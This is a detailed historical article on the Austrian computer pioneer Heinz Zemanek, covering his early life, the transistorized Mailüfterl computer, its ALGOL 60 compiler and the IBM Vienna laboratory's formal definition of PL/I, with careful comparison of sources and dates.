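# Heinz Zemanek: Life and Work of an Austrian Computer Pioneer

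## Who was Heinz Zemanek, and how did he come to build computers?

Heinz Zemanek (1 January 1920 – 16 July 2014) was an Austrian engineer who led the team that built the Mailüfterl, one of the first computers made with transistors, at the Technische Hochschule in Vienna (TH Wien, now TU Wien). He then founded and ran IBM's laboratory in Vienna, known for its mathematical definition of the programming language PL/I. From 1971 to 1974 he was president of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), the worldwide union of national computer societies.

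Most of what historians know about Zemanek's early years comes from Zemanek himself, chiefly from two long interviews. William Aspray, a historian of computing, recorded the first, *Oral history interview with Heinz Zemanek* (1987), over two days in Vienna; the transcript runs to 110 pages. The mathematician Philip Davis conducted the second, *An interview with Heinz Zemanek* (2005), when Zemanek was 85. In both, Zemanek was recalling events from forty to sixty years earlier, and he liked a good story. Astarte (2019), in *Formalising Meaning*, a history of programming-language theory that draws heavily on the 1987 interview, warns that he tended to pick fitting dates after the fact.

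### School, war and a thesis on short pulses

Zemanek grew up in a Viennese family with little money. A few years after the First World War, his father, an accountant, gave up his post with a Vienna firm and set out to work in Slovenia, which had been Austrian until 1918. Slovenia now belonged to Yugoslavia, and the job would have meant changing nationality. The family moved back in the late 1920s. The computer scientist Christiane Floyd told this story in *Laudatio für Heinz Zemanek*, a speech for his 85th birthday, to show how much the family still thought in terms of the old monarchy. Zemanek became a keen Boy Scout. Scouting took him abroad before the Second World War, and he later said it had taught him how to make contacts.

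He passed his school-leaving examination in 1937. According to Astarte, it was doubtful that he could go on to study until his family scraped the money together. His father wanted him to be an engineer because he had noticed at work that the engineers really understood the business. Zemanek chose telecommunications, partly because he was not good at the detailed drawings that other branches of engineering required and partly because he found it closer to its underlying theory. He started at the TH Wien in 1937 according to Floyd, or in 1938 according to Astarte.

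Just before war broke out in 1939, he was visiting friends in France with official permission, so he missed the first call-ups. The TH Wien then ran three short terms in one year instead of the usual two, which let him complete the second part of his course that year. He told Davis that he finished his last laboratory exercise on a Wednesday in early October 1940 and reported to the barracks that Friday as a signals soldier. *Heinz Zemanek*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society, dates his army service from 1939, but his own account is too specific to reject on that basis.

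After postings in Romania and Bulgaria, Zemanek spent about two years in Salonika, in occupied Greece, teaching at the German army's signals school. He remained a private because his file described him as a "typical Viennese", which ruled out promotion to non-commissioned officer, and he was grateful for it. He also played the piano for his company, which earned him extra food. In 2005 he remembered Salonika as a very fine time for learning the practical side of his trade. Floyd contrasted this memory with the terrible things that happened close by. Zemanek did not mention to Davis that between March and August 1943 the German occupiers deported almost the whole Jewish community of the city, more than 45,000 people, nearly all of them to Auschwitz.

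In October 1943 he managed to transfer to radar development for the German air force. He knew the work came much too late to affect the war, but it suited him perfectly because he could sit his remaining examinations and start his diploma thesis, the last requirement for an engineering degree. He worked briefly in Berlin and then in Ulm, in southern Germany. While in Ulm, he found a thesis supervisor, Richard Feldtkeller, a well-known specialist in electrical filters at the technical university in Stuttgart.

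The thesis was called "On the generation of short pulses from a sine wave", according to Wagner, in *Heinz Zemanek and the Curious Story of the "Mailüfterl"*, TU Wien's own account of him. Zemanek's short version of the title was the production of a microsecond. Radar depends on such pulses, since a radar set sends out a brief burst of radio waves and times the echo, and a long burst blurs the distance. The method has three steps:

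1. Take a sine wave, the smooth, regular oscillation that an ordinary electrical oscillator delivers.
2. Amplify it far beyond what the amplifier can put out. The amplifier cuts off the tops and bottoms, and the result is nearly a square wave, flat at a high value, then flat at a low one, with steep edges between.
3. Differentiate the square wave, that is, pass it through a circuit whose output follows the rate of change of its input. On the flat stretches nothing changes and the output is zero. At each edge there is a short spike, upwards where the wave rises and downwards where it falls.

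The harder the amplifier is driven, the shorter the spike. If the sine wave has frequency *f* and would reach a height *A* without the cut-off, and the amplifier clips it at plus and minus *V*, then each edge lasts roughly *V*/(π*fA*). With illustrative figures of 10,000 oscillations a second and an *A* about thirty-two times *V*, the edge lasts one microsecond. The subject turned out to be useful, because electronic computers of the following decade worked with much the same kind of pulses.

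Zemanek respected Feldtkeller but thought his methods were outdated. Feldtkeller designed filters, circuits that let some frequencies through and block others, by trial and error. A colleague in Berlin, very probably Wilhelm Cauer, had found a formula that gave the circuit's structure directly. Zemanek told Davis that engineers could have used it to design filters automatically if computers had existed.

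He submitted the thesis in Vienna in 1944 because he did not trust the German universities at that stage of the war. The transcript of the 2005 interview mistakenly names the "University of Vienna" as the place where he submitted it. The Computer History Museum repeats the error in its summary of the interview, and the abstract of the 1987 interview wrongly places his computer at the same university. Zemanek studied, taught and built his machines at the TH Wien, a separate institution. Floyd, who studied at the University of Vienna, stressed the difference in her speech.

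### An assistant in postwar Vienna

When the war ended, Zemanek was in Germany, and he deliberately stayed there for some months. He had heard that the Soviet authorities, one of the four occupying powers in Vienna, had taken people who knew much less than he did to work in Moscow, partly against their will. He decided not to go home until they were back, which was in February 1946.

When Zemanek returned to the TH Wien, it had lost much of its teaching staff, bombs had damaged its buildings, and the Nazi years had compromised it politically. From 1947 he worked there as an assistant, at the lowest grade, in the institute for low-current technology, as telecommunications and electronics were then called. The post gave him more freedom than its rank suggests. The head of the department had been prosecuted by the Nazi government and had fled to Holland. After his return he had little wish to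 supervise projects closely, so the assistants ran them. They had almost no budget, but they had diploma students, who each needed a thesis topic. Zemanek put his students to work in teams on larger projects and had each write up a separate part, so that the TH Wien could still examine them individually. This arrangement, which Astarte calls unusual, later supplied most of the labour for the Mailüfterl.

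The assistants also had much to catch up on, because American research had continued through the war while Austria was cut off from it. Computers were only one of many subjects they could have taken up. Zemanek said in 2005 that no particular person had drawn him to computers, and that nobody could have known at the beginning that they would win out over the other subjects.

He spent 1948–49 in France on a French government scholarship, at the Sorbonne, the École Normale Supérieure and the laboratories of the French post and telephone service. There he came across several groups that had tried and failed to build computers. He told Aspray in 1987 that this had taught him "to be very careful before you enter a computer enterprise" and to wait for the right moment, which for him came with the transistor. His caution sounds more planned in this retelling than it can have been at the time, but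 it fits his next few years, when he stuck to small machines that a few students could finish.

Meanwhile he earned his doctorate, which seems to have been on time-division telegraphy. In this method, several messages share one line by taking very brief turns, and a synchronized switch at the far end separates them again. In 2005 he called this his diploma work, but he had already described his diploma thesis as the one on pulses, so he probably meant the doctorate. Wagner dates the degree to 1950 and the IEEE Computer Society to 1951, and there is no good reason to prefer either. An abstract of a 1972 interview, listed by Unpaywall, gives 1959, which is certainly too late and may come from confusion with his next qualification.

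That was the habilitation, the second and larger thesis that entitles its author to lecture at a university in his own right. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, had treated messages essentially as signals in time. Zemanek first wanted to develop a parallel theory in terms of frequencies, but he could not find the mathematics for it. He later thought he had needed the Walsh functions, which Davis's own teacher had published in the 1920s. His ten years as an assistant were running out, so he turned to a problem of the mathematician John von Neumann's. Von Neumann had shown how to make a reliable network out of unreliable parts by sending each signal along a bundle of lines and taking the majority value, but the bundles had to be enormous. Zemanek told Davis that he reduced the number of lines from about 100,000 to 100 by adding feedback. Wagner dates the habilitation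 to 1958, while the IEEE Computer Society dates his appointment as a *Dozent*, or lecturer, to 1959. Both dates could be right if the appointment followed the qualification by some months. He left his assistant's post for IBM in 1961.

### Tortoises, a homeostat and a mouse

In January 1952 an older professor gave Zemanek a copy of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a common science of control and communication in animals and machines. Zemanek read it but still did not know what cybernetics was. He then looked for actual machines, found three, and had his students build versions of all of them, which he liked to say nobody else had done.

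The first was the tortoise of the British neurologist W. Grey Walter, a small vehicle with a conditioned reflex. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that a dog that often hears a bell when it is fed will eventually salivate at the bell alone, and will lose the habit if the food stops coming. In Walter's machine, a light stood for the food and a whistle for the bell. Ewald Eichler built the Vienna version as his diploma project in 1954. A web page on it, *1954* (2009), reproduces a long-exposure photograph of one of its runs, with a lamp on the tortoise's back tracing the path. The machine circles in search of light. When it bumps into the edge of its pen, it reverses in a straight line and then drives forward in a curve, repeating this if necessary until it is out of the corner. When its photocell catches the beam of a lamp, it heads for the lamp, but contact overrides light, so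 an obstacle on the way makes it turn aside and lose the beam. When it gets so close that the light dazzles it, it turns away and starts searching again. Its steering was cruder than Walter's, with only two positions. A French newsreel of 1955 nevertheless credited the tortoise with a will of its own.

The second machine was the homeostat of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a set of linked electrical units that change their own settings after a disturbance until they balance again. One of Zemanek's students, who came from a plastics factory, gave the Vienna copy a handsome casing.

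Zemanek and his student Richard Eier improved on Shannon's mechanical mouse, which finds its way through a maze. Shannon's device stored the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. Zemanek and Eier added two more bits of memory per square for what they called Ariadne's thread, after the Greek myth. The thread kept the mouse from running in circles forever and let it find its way back from the goal to the start. Floyd points out that computer scientists later described this mathematically as backtracking and that it has become a standard exercise for beginning programmers. The overview page *heinz zemanek* dates the maze to 1959, so the cybernetic work went on alongside the Mailüfterl.

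The same goes for a second, far more elaborate tortoise, also from 1959. The Hungarian neurologist A. J. Angyan was stuck in Vienna waiting for an American visa, and the student Hans Kretz turned Angyan's knowledge of animal behaviour into a circuit with two linked conditioned reflexes. Its six two-valued state variables allowed 64 combinations. About forty occurred, some only for a while before the machine returned to a more stable one. Talking with Angyan was the hard part. Zemanek and Kretz would put his descriptions into logical form and read him the consequences, and he would protest that he had never said that. They would answer that it followed from what he had said, and all three would go back and rephrase. Zemanek said these sessions gave him his sense of how much changes and gets lost when ordinary language is turned into a formal description. Such formalization became the main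 work of his IBM laboratory.

### Relays, tubes and transistors

In the early 1950s Zemanek's students also built at least two larger machines out of telephone relays. One of them analysed logical expressions, following a British model by McCallum and Smith at the firm Ferranti. The operator entered an expression made of "and", "or" and "not" by plugging in cables, much as on a telephone switchboard. The machine then tried every combination of true and false for up to seven variables (at most 2⁷ = 128 cases) and recorded a yes or a no for each.

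Such a machine does one kind of job, while a general-purpose computer can do any job for which someone has written a program, a list of instructions for the machine to follow. A compiler is a program that translates other programs from a language convenient for people into the instructions of a particular machine.

Underneath, all these devices consist of switches that other switches can operate. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which amounts to "and"; two side by side pass it if either is closed, which amounts to "or". From these and a switch that reverses its input one can build circuits that calculate. The difference lies in what does the switching:

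- A relay, as the German computer builder Konrad Zuse (1954) described it in a patent, is a controllable switch in which an electromagnet connects two conductors. A piece of metal has to move each time, and that takes thousandths of a second.
- In a vacuum tube a heated electrode gives off electrons inside an airless glass bulb, and a voltage on a wire grid in their path lets them through or holds them back. Nothing moves except electrons, so the tube is thousands of times faster, but the heating uses power all the time.
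- A transistor does the same work in a small piece of semiconductor crystal, where a weak current controls a stronger one. It has no moving parts and needs no heating.

When Zemanek began to think seriously about a computer, he made a small relay model, but he did not want to go further with relay machines, which he told Davis were already obsolete. Tubes were the normal choice at the time, but they were hard to get in Vienna. A tube computer also needed a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turned into heat that had to be removed, and he had seen the trouble this caused builders elsewhere, mainly in Germany. As an assistant with no money in a poor city, he decided against tubes. In the spring of 1954 he started work on a computer that would use transistors throughout.

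## How was the Mailüfterl built, and what could it do?

Zemanek had no commission to build a computer, and his institute had no budget for one. He later joked that the project was "semi-illegal", the work of a small university assistant and a group of students. His professor, Eugen Skudrzyk, found 30,000 schillings for it, about a tenth of what Zemanek needed. Wagner therefore goes a little too far in writing that they had no financial or legal support from the TH Wien.

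### Parts, money and people

In 1954 Zemanek asked the Dutch electrical firm Philips to donate transistors. Philips agreed, but offered only a slow type made for hearing aids, which amplify speech and never have to switch quickly. Zemanek told Davis that the team still had to buy the fast ones. *An Austrian star of European computing* (Fasching-Kapfenberger, 2013), an article for Google, says that Philips donated all the transistors and diodes. If the team did buy some, they were probably few. The Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research agency, reported in its January 1958 newsletter that the machine had about 3,000 transistors, all low-frequency types. The machine also had 5,000 germanium diodes, which let current through in only one direction.

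More than 35 companies gave materials, according to Fasching-Kapfenberger. The project also needed cash because, as Zemanek told Davis, nobody can develop a computer with diploma theses alone. Most of the cash, 250,000 schillings, came from the banker Josef Joham, whom Zemanek knew from the Boy Scouts. Fasching-Kapfenberger instead credits an Austrian bankers' association, also reached through the Scouts, and Joham may have arranged the money through it. With Skudrzyk's grant, the total was 280,000 schillings, roughly 11,000 US dollars at the time.

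Konrad Zuse's company paid Rudolf Bodo, a member of the team, on condition that he join the company afterwards. It also supplied the circuit diagrams of its tube computer, the Z22. In return, the company could expect to gain an engineer with transistor experience for its next model, the Z23.

Six people worked under Zemanek:

- Rudolf Bodo planned the machine's overall layout, which engineers now call its architecture.
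- Kurt Bandat built the core store, the small fast memory made of magnetic rings.
- Viktor Kudielka built the drum store, the large slow memory on a rotating cylinder.
- Kurt Walk dealt with the physics of the transistors.
- Eugen Mühldorf worked part-time on the paper-tape reader.
- Peter Lucas joined later and did the programming.

Zemanek had recruited through the group theses he was already supervising. He gave suitable topics to students he could imagine on the team, and they went full-time once they had graduated. He chose the technology, found the parts and the money, and held the group together, while the others did much of the detailed engineering. Some of this engineering was new to everyone in Vienna. Kudielka's drum needed long trials, and the team had to develop its own plastic to coat the reading heads.

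### The name and the dates

Large American computers of the time had names such as Whirlwind, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Typhoon, at the electronics company RCA. At a conference in Darmstadt in about 1955, Zemanek announced that he would build a transistor computer in Vienna. He said that hearing-aid transistors could not make it a whirlwind but would be enough for a Viennese *Mailüfterl*, a May breeze. A German colleague urged him to keep the name. Several serious people objected, including the Austrian chancellor, who complained about it in his memoirs. Wagner places the naming in 1958, when the machine was nearly finished. But the Office of Naval Research printed the name and explained the joke in January 1958, so Zemanek's earlier date is more likely.

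The name also affected how Zemanek dated the work. He told Aspray in 1987 that construction had lasted from 1956 to 1958 and that, because the machine was called the Mailüfterl, both dates had to be in May, which was "almost correct". Astarte warned about his dates because of this remark.

The newsletter of January 1958 gives different dates. The team began developing circuits in spring 1956, started construction in May 1957 and expected to finish in December 1957. Zemanek's date of May 1956 therefore roughly matches the start of the circuit work, a year before construction began.

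The completion date is harder to settle. Astarte thinks the machine was probably complete before May 1958, because a US Navy survey from that spring already listed it. If the survey is this newsletter, as the matching page numbers suggest, the listing is weak evidence, since the entry gives completion only as a forecast. The safest date for a working computer is 27 May 1958, when the machine carried out its first recorded calculation, for which we have a specific number and a running time.

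### How the machine worked

The finished computer was 4 metres wide, 2.5 metres high and half a metre deep. It drew about 400 watts and needed no air conditioning.

The Mailüfterl handled information in words of 48 bits, a bit being a single zero or one. Four bits represented a decimal digit, so each word held twelve digits: ten for the number, one for its sign and one for marks and checks. The team used a code named after the American engineer George Stibitz, which writes each digit as the binary number three higher, so zero is 0011 and nine is 1100. Flipping every bit of a digit gives its difference from nine. Three is 0110, for example, and flipping its bits gives 1001, which is six. The machine could therefore subtract with its adder, by adding the flipped digits.

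The bits of a word went through the adder one after another, which saved transistors but took time. The drum determined the machine's speed. It was a magnetically coated bronze cylinder, 7 inches across and 16 inches long, that turned 3,000 times a minute. Each of its 200 tracks held 50 words, 10,000 in all. One turn took 20 milliseconds (ms), so a new word reached the reading head every 0.4 ms. The Office of Naval Research gives the basic frequency as 132,000 pulses a second, while Zemanek told Davis it was 133,000. Both could be rounded from 132,500, which would be the frequency if each word occupied 53 pulses, 48 for the bits and five for a gap (53 pulses × 50 words × 50 turns a second).

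*Mailüfterl Emulator*, Kehrer's description of his emulator for modern computers, puts an addition at 0.8 ms. This is two word times, enough to read an instruction and then the number it refers to. The newsletter had forecast a somewhat faster 0.6 ms per instruction, and Walk (2002), in *Roots of Computing in Austria*, recalled an internal speed of 2,000 words a second, or 0.5 ms per word.

At any of these speeds, the drum slowed the machine considerably. A word the program needed might be about to reach the head or might have just passed it, so the average wait was half a turn, or 10 ms, long enough for about twelve additions. Programmers could shorten the wait by placing instructions on the drum so that each one came round at the right moment. For this purpose, every instruction in the transistor computer at Manchester, whose only store was a drum, included the address of the next one,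 as the University of Manchester's *The Transistor Computer* explains.

The Mailüfterl's core store held only 50 words, exactly one drum track, but the machine could reach any of them immediately. A loop of 40 instructions that runs 100 times takes about 43 seconds if the machine has to fetch each instruction from a random place on the drum. If the program first copies the loop into the core store, which takes one wait and one turn of the drum, about 0.03 seconds, the loop then needs only 3.2 seconds.

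The instructions themselves did more work than was usual. Each one filled a whole word:

| Part of the instruction | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and checks | 4 | Tells instructions from numbers and helps to detect single-bit errors |
| Condition | 4 | Says when the machine should carry out the instruction |
| Functions | 16 | Says what to do and how to interpret the address |
| Index | 8 | Can be added to the address |
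| Address | 16 | Four decimal digits that name a place in the store |

A condition can be, for example, that the accumulator (the register in which results build up) holds a negative number, or that the operator has turned on a certain switch. One function bit makes the machine add the index to the address, and another makes it treat the address as the location of the real address. A program can then work through a list without rewriting its own instructions.

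The condition was useful in division, for example. A machine without a division circuit can divide 17 by 5 by subtracting 5 repeatedly, which gives 12, 7, 2 and –3. The last subtraction was one too many, so the machine adds 5 back, leaving a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Many computers need a test, a jump and an addition to make this correction, but the Mailüfterl could do it with a single instruction that adds 5 if the accumulator is negative.

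Multiplication and division were subroutines, short programs kept on the drum, because circuits for them would have needed more transistors. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers took 26 ms, which is plausible for repeated addition. Ten digits with an average value of 4.5 require 45 additions, and the machine could repeat an addition without reading the instruction again. At 0.4 ms for each addition and 0.8 ms for each of ten shifts, the total is 26 ms, although the real subroutine may have spent its time differently.

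### A prime number and 3,856 series of tones

On 27 May 1958 the Mailüfterl took 66 minutes to show that 5,073,548,261 is prime. According to WKO's essay *Was kann und was soll künstliche Intelligenz*, Zemanek's program established that this one number was prime. Wagner says that the machine "calculated" the prime, which could suggest a search.

How it did so has to be reconstructed. A number that is not prime has a divisor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root, here about 71,229. An odd number has no even divisors, so it is enough to try 3, 5, 7 and so on, which takes some 35,600 divisions. In 66 minutes, that allows about 0.11 seconds for each, the time of roughly 140 additions. This is reasonable for a ten-digit division by subroutine, including some waits for the drum. The timing does not prove that the program worked this way, because it could also have tried the even numbers,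 at about 0.056 seconds per division.

The best-known application was musical. In twelve-tone music, the composer arranges all twelve notes of the octave in a series. The composer Hanns Jelinek was interested in series that also use every interval between neighbouring notes, from one semitone to eleven, exactly once. Lucas wrote the program, and by 1961 the machine had generated all 3,856 such series, according to the US Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1961).

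That total counts only series that begin on the same note, since moving a whole series up or down changes no interval. The other eleven notes can follow in 11! = 39,916,800 orders. Wagner gives the running time as 60 hours, which would allow 5.4 ms for each order, or fewer than seven additions. No program could check eleven intervals in that time, so Lucas must have found a way to discard many orders at once. The obvious way is to abandon a partial series as soon as an interval repeats. Walk, who also praised Lucas's clever optimization, remembered that the machine ran overnight, which is hard to reconcile with 60 hours unless Walk was thinking of a single stage of the work.

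Zemanek called this the first practical application. Astarte suspects that he favored this account because he loved music, but Walk also counted the application among the first.

The team connected a tone generator to the computer so it could play the series. Richard Eier, who had worked on the maze with Zemanek, joked that as soon as the result sounded halfway harmonious, you knew you had made a mistake. The engineers also linked the accumulator to the telephone, so they could call from home during a long calculation and hear from the "melody" whether the program was still running.

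Most of the machine's time probably went on less entertaining work. Zemanek (1959) had announced in *Mailüfterl* that it would deal with numerical problems and, in particular, problems of logic. By 1961 the team had a program that reduced logical expressions with up to 16 variables to a simpler equivalent form, whereas the relay machine of the early 1950s could handle only seven. Engineers can use such a reduction to build the same circuit with fewer parts. The US Army's European Research Office sponsored this work. The team also attached 16 input lines, which the computer could sample 50 times a second to analyse real switching circuits.

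Work on the cybernetic models continued in software on the Mailüfterl, which simulated several learning devices, including the conditioned reflex that Zemanek, Kretz and Angyan had built into their tortoise. A chess program was too ambitious and failed.

### Was it the first in Europe?

Two British machines cast doubt on the claim by Walk and the IEEE Computer Society that the Mailüfterl was the first fully transistorized computer in Europe.

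A small experimental transistor computer was running at Manchester in November 1953, and a full-size version followed in April 1955. This does not quite refute the claim by itself, because History of Information's *Manchester's Experimental Transistor Computer* describes the machine as using "mainly" transistors as switches, and its clock circuit still had a few tubes.

The machine at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, has no such weakness. *A transistor digital computer*, by the machine's designers, Yarborough, Barnes and colleagues (1956), describes a computer with a drum store whose only active circuit elements were about 330 transistors. The computer ran a test program in February 1955 and offered a regular computing service from August 1956, when the Vienna team was still developing circuits.

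At least two transistorized computers preceded the Mailüfterl. The Computer History Museum's *1953*, a history of the change from tubes to transistors, includes the American TRADIC of 1954 and a Japanese machine of 1956.

Kehrer and Fasching-Kapfenberger make the narrower claim that the Mailüfterl was the first fully transistorized computer on the European mainland. The German summary of Drugowitsch's TU Wien thesis, *Der zweite Frühling des "Mailüfterl"* (2009), narrows this further to the first *decimal* one, but the English summary omits that word. The mainland claim may well be right, but it is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests. Siemens in Germany and Electrologica in the Netherlands were developing transistor computers in the same years, and an industrial prototype that worked before May 1958 would disprove it. The evidence supports only the claim that the Mailüfterl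 was one of the first fully transistorized computers in Europe, and possibly the first on the mainland.

The Mailüfterl was, however, much larger than its British predecessors, with about nine times as many transistors as the Harwell machine. It also seems to have been dependable. Jelinek's program needed at least a night on the Mailüfterl, whereas the full-size Manchester computer ran for an average of only an hour and a half without error in 1955, when transistors were still poor. When Davis asked Zemanek in 2005 about his significant accomplishments, he named getting a computer going at all in the Vienna of the 1950s and did not insist on a record.

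### The ALGOL 60 compiler

Once the machine worked, Zemanek concluded that a small university group could not compete with the big manufacturers in hardware, so he turned to software. Programming the Mailüfterl in its own complicated instructions was slow and took considerable ingenuity. To show the computer's value, the group needed a compiler for a more convenient language.

Zemanek's group first considered FORTRAN, but this was an IBM product, and IBM offered no help with writing a compiler. Friedrich Bauer, a German computer scientist who was helping to design ALGOL, suggested that language instead and assured Zemanek that it would be trivial to implement. The group joined the discussions that led to ALGOL 60, published in 1960. Lucas then took charge of the compiler, helped by Hans Bekič, who was still a doctoral student. They finished it in 1961, and it was in use by July.

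Lucas later described the experience as "painful". Someone who writes programs in a language can avoid the parts he does not understand, but a compiler has to deal with every program that the language allows. Several features of ALGOL 60 were manageable on their own and became very difficult in combination:

- A block is a section of a program with variables of its own, which exist only while the machine is working inside it.
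- A procedure is a named piece of program that other parts can call. It can call itself, which is known as recursion, and then several copies of the same variable exist at once.
- A program can hand one procedure to another as an argument. When the second procedure calls it, the machine must find the copies of the variables that belonged to it originally, even if newer copies with the same names have appeared since.
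- A *goto* statement jumps to another place in the program. If it leaves several blocks and procedures at once, the machine must discard exactly the right copies.

A compiler writer needs one definite answer for every such case, but the description of ALGOL 60 did not always give one. Lucas and Bekič kept finding ambiguities, mostly in its semantics (the meaning of programs, as opposed to their grammar). Walk saw a more general problem behind this. Designers advertised the new languages as machine-independent, but the manuals did not explain what a program's meaning depended on instead.

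In 1962 Lucas and Bekič wrote a technical report on the lessons from the compiler, including the difficulty of working without a complete and unambiguous definition of the language. They had begun to hope that a mathematical model could provide one, and that compiler writers could then systematically derive their designs from it and justify them.

### From Vienna to Linz and back

IBM bought the Mailüfterl in 1961 and moved it, along with the team, to its new Vienna offices that September. Wagner writes that IBM used essential parts of the machine's technology in the System/360, the very successful family of computers it announced in 1964. He does not name those parts, and the claim is hard to believe because the Mailüfterl used hearing-aid transistors, a drum memory and an adder that handled one bit at a time.

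The computer stopped working in 1965, and IBM retired it the following year. It went to the university in Linz and then, in 1973, to the Technical Museum in Vienna, which exhibited it next to a chessboard. Some of its software has survived, and Kehrer's emulator, first written in 2007, runs programs from the 1950s and early 1960s that had probably not run for decades.

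## What did the IBM Laboratory Vienna achieve, and what was Zemanek's part?

By 1961 Zemanek's group had outgrown the TH Wien, which could not employ all of his students after they graduated. He wanted a company that would take both the machine and the people, and he considered Siemens and IBM. At Siemens the group could have worked in German, but would have had to move to Munich. IBM was larger and richer, could house everyone in Vienna and offered access to American research. Zemanek had also met IBM's director of research, Emanuel Piore, at a congress in Paris in 1959, and later described Piore as his "protector" in the company. IBM people used to say that they had called Zemanek, while he said that he had selected IBM, and he told Aspray that both versions were partly true. According to Astarte, governments were pressing IBM to spend money in the countries where it earned it, and a laboratory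 would complement its Austrian sales office.

The group moved to offices on the Parkring in central Vienna on 3 September 1961, starting there with about two dozen people. As the IBM Science Group Vienna, it reported to IBM's German laboratory in Böblingen. It had no product of its own to look after, so it could take on long projects, but it still had to find a direction. An early project on synthetic speech went well enough for IBM to move it to Germany, then to France and finally to America for production. According to an IBM press briefing, the group was promoted to a laboratory in its own right on 6 December 1964. Zemanek did not like to commit to a date, though he sometimes gave 1 January 1965, his 45th birthday.

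### The conference at Baden

The group found its direction at a conference. In September 1963, IFIP's technical committee on programming languages (TC-2), which Zemanek chaired, was planning a small meeting for specialists. The minutes that Astarte examined show that Zemanek proposed a conference on some topic in programming languages, and that Friedrich Bauer and the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur supplied the topic, the formal description of such languages. Zemanek later told the story as if the topic had been his idea.

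Zemanek did most of the organizing. He brought 51 invited experts from twelve countries to Baden, near Vienna, from 14 to 18 September 1964, and persuaded IBM to share the cost, since IFIP had contributed only $200. He also made his own staff the conference secretaries. They carried portable tape recorders to anyone who wanted to join a discussion and had to say the person's name into the microphone first, so they had to know who everyone was. Most of them were new to the subject. Erich Neuhold, who had finished his diploma only a year earlier, could not follow all the English.

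Three speakers mattered most for what the group did next:

- John McCarthy, the American inventor of the language LISP, defined a tiny part of ALGOL 60 with a mathematical function. It takes a program and a starting state, essentially the values of the variables, and computes the final state.
- Peter Landin, a British computer scientist, translated ALGOL 60 into a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, and designed an imaginary machine with several parts to evaluate the result.
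- Christopher Strachey, also British, wanted to describe programs directly as functions. He argued that it is much easier to find out whether two functions are equivalent than whether two machines that work differently will always produce the same results.

The Vienna group first took up McCarthy's and Landin's ideas, along with work by Calvin Elgot of IBM on mathematical models of computers. By December 1964 Hans Bekič had written a report in which he treated a statement in a program as a function from states to states. A year later McCarthy came to Vienna to teach the group his method.

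Astarte (2025), in *Conceptualising Programming Language Semantics*, credits the Baden conference with catalysing European computer science. This was less obvious at the time. When the ALGOL committee met directly afterwards, several members were disappointed that the conference had not produced a description method they could simply adopt. Zemanek's staff, however, benefited immediately, because they had met nearly everyone in the field just before they needed its ideas for PL/I.

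### What the PL/I manual left open

A committee of three IBM employees and three members of SHARE, IBM's user group, began designing PL/I in October 1963 and was supposed to finish by December. Neither Zemanek nor his group designed the language. It was meant to serve both scientific and business users on the new System/360 computers. One of its design principles was that any combination of symbols with a reasonably sensible meaning should be legal.

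The first draft reached Vienna in March 1964, and the group responded with a 52-page critique, which had limited influence on the design. At the group's request, IBM's laboratory in Hursley, England, which had taken over development, added ALGOL's BEGIN and END markers for blocks. The group also wanted to remove a feature for reserving storage at arbitrary points in a program, but the designers kept it.

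More importantly, Zemanek went to IBM's management as soon as the draft arrived and argued that the language needed a formal definition. In theory, every System/360 model would run the same programs, but the models had very different hardware and needed different compilers. The compiler writers had only a manual in ordinary English from which to work out what a program meant.

Suppose, for example, that the variable *x* is 1. The procedure *f* doubles *x*, the procedure *g* adds 3 to *x*, and each returns the new value. A program then computes *f* + *g*. If *f* runs first, it returns 2 and *g* then returns 5, which gives 7. If *g* runs first, it returns 4 and *f* then returns 8, which gives 12. A manual that explains "+" as the sum of two values does not specify the order, so two careful compiler writers can produce compilers that give different results. PL/I left the order of such evaluations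 open by design, so a correct definition of the language has to allow both 7 and 12.

### How the definition worked

The Vienna method first translated the program from a string of characters into a tree, called the abstract syntax, in which *f* + *g* becomes a node for addition with one branch for each operand. The translation removed differences that do not affect meaning. For instance, a PL/I programmer could scatter variable declarations across a block, and the translator collected them in one place.

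An abstract machine then executed the tree. At any moment it was in a certain state, a mathematical object with six main parts:

| Part of the state | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Environment | A unique internal name for each name that the program can use at this point |
| Denotation directory | What each internal name stands for: the value of a variable, or the text of a procedure and the environment it belongs to |
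| Unique-name counter | The number from which the machine makes the next internal name |
| Dump | The environments of blocks and procedures that have begun but not finished |
| Control | A tree of the actions still to be done |
| Control information | The program text, the current place in it and a record of nested calls |

The machine looks up a variable in two stages, mapping its name to an internal name and the internal name to a value. This solved problems that had troubled Lucas and Bekič in their ALGOL 60 compiler. When a procedure calls itself, each call gets new internal names, so the copies of its variables stay separate. When two names refer to the same variable, both map to the same internal name, so a change made through one is visible through the other. For a *goto*, the machine discards environments until it reaches the one that contains the destination, and continues from there.

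The transition function takes a state and produces the next one, and the machine repeats this until it reaches an end state, if it ever does. The meaning of the program is this behaviour, and particularly the end state. Where the language does not fix the order of execution, the function produces a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The actions that may come next are at the ends of the branches in the control tree, and all of them are equally valid.

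In the invented example, the machine starts with *x* = 1 and with both calls waiting. The transition function gives two next states:

- In one, *f* has returned 2, *x* is 2 and *g* is waiting. The machine then runs *g*, which leaves *x* at 5 and makes the sum 7.
- In the other, *g* has returned 4, *x* is 4 and *f* is waiting. The machine then runs *f*, which leaves *x* at 8 and makes the sum 12.

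The definition yields the set of both end states, and a compiler is correct if its program reaches either one. This version treats each call as a single step. The real control tree divided calls into smaller steps, and the machine could switch branches in the middle of a call. If that is allowed here, *f* could double *x* to 2 and *g* could then raise it to 5 before either returned a value. Both would then return 5, and the set would also contain 10. Anyone writing a formal definition has to decide whether to allow such results.

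### Three versions

In October 1965 the Vienna and Hursley laboratories divided the work. The existing manual counted as the first Universal Language Document (ULD), Hursley would write a second in carefully structured English, and Vienna would write a fully formal third. (The Vienna laboratory later used ULD to stand for Universal Language *Definition*.) Whenever the Vienna group found a gap or contradiction in PL/I, it sent Hursley a numbered note.

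The first of these notes, by Bekič, was about recursion. The designers had made a mistake in the rules that determine which copy of a procedure a name refers to. Bekič showed them that a well-known test program by the American computer scientist Donald Knuth would not work properly under their rules. IBM adopted his correction for the second release of its main PL/I compiler.

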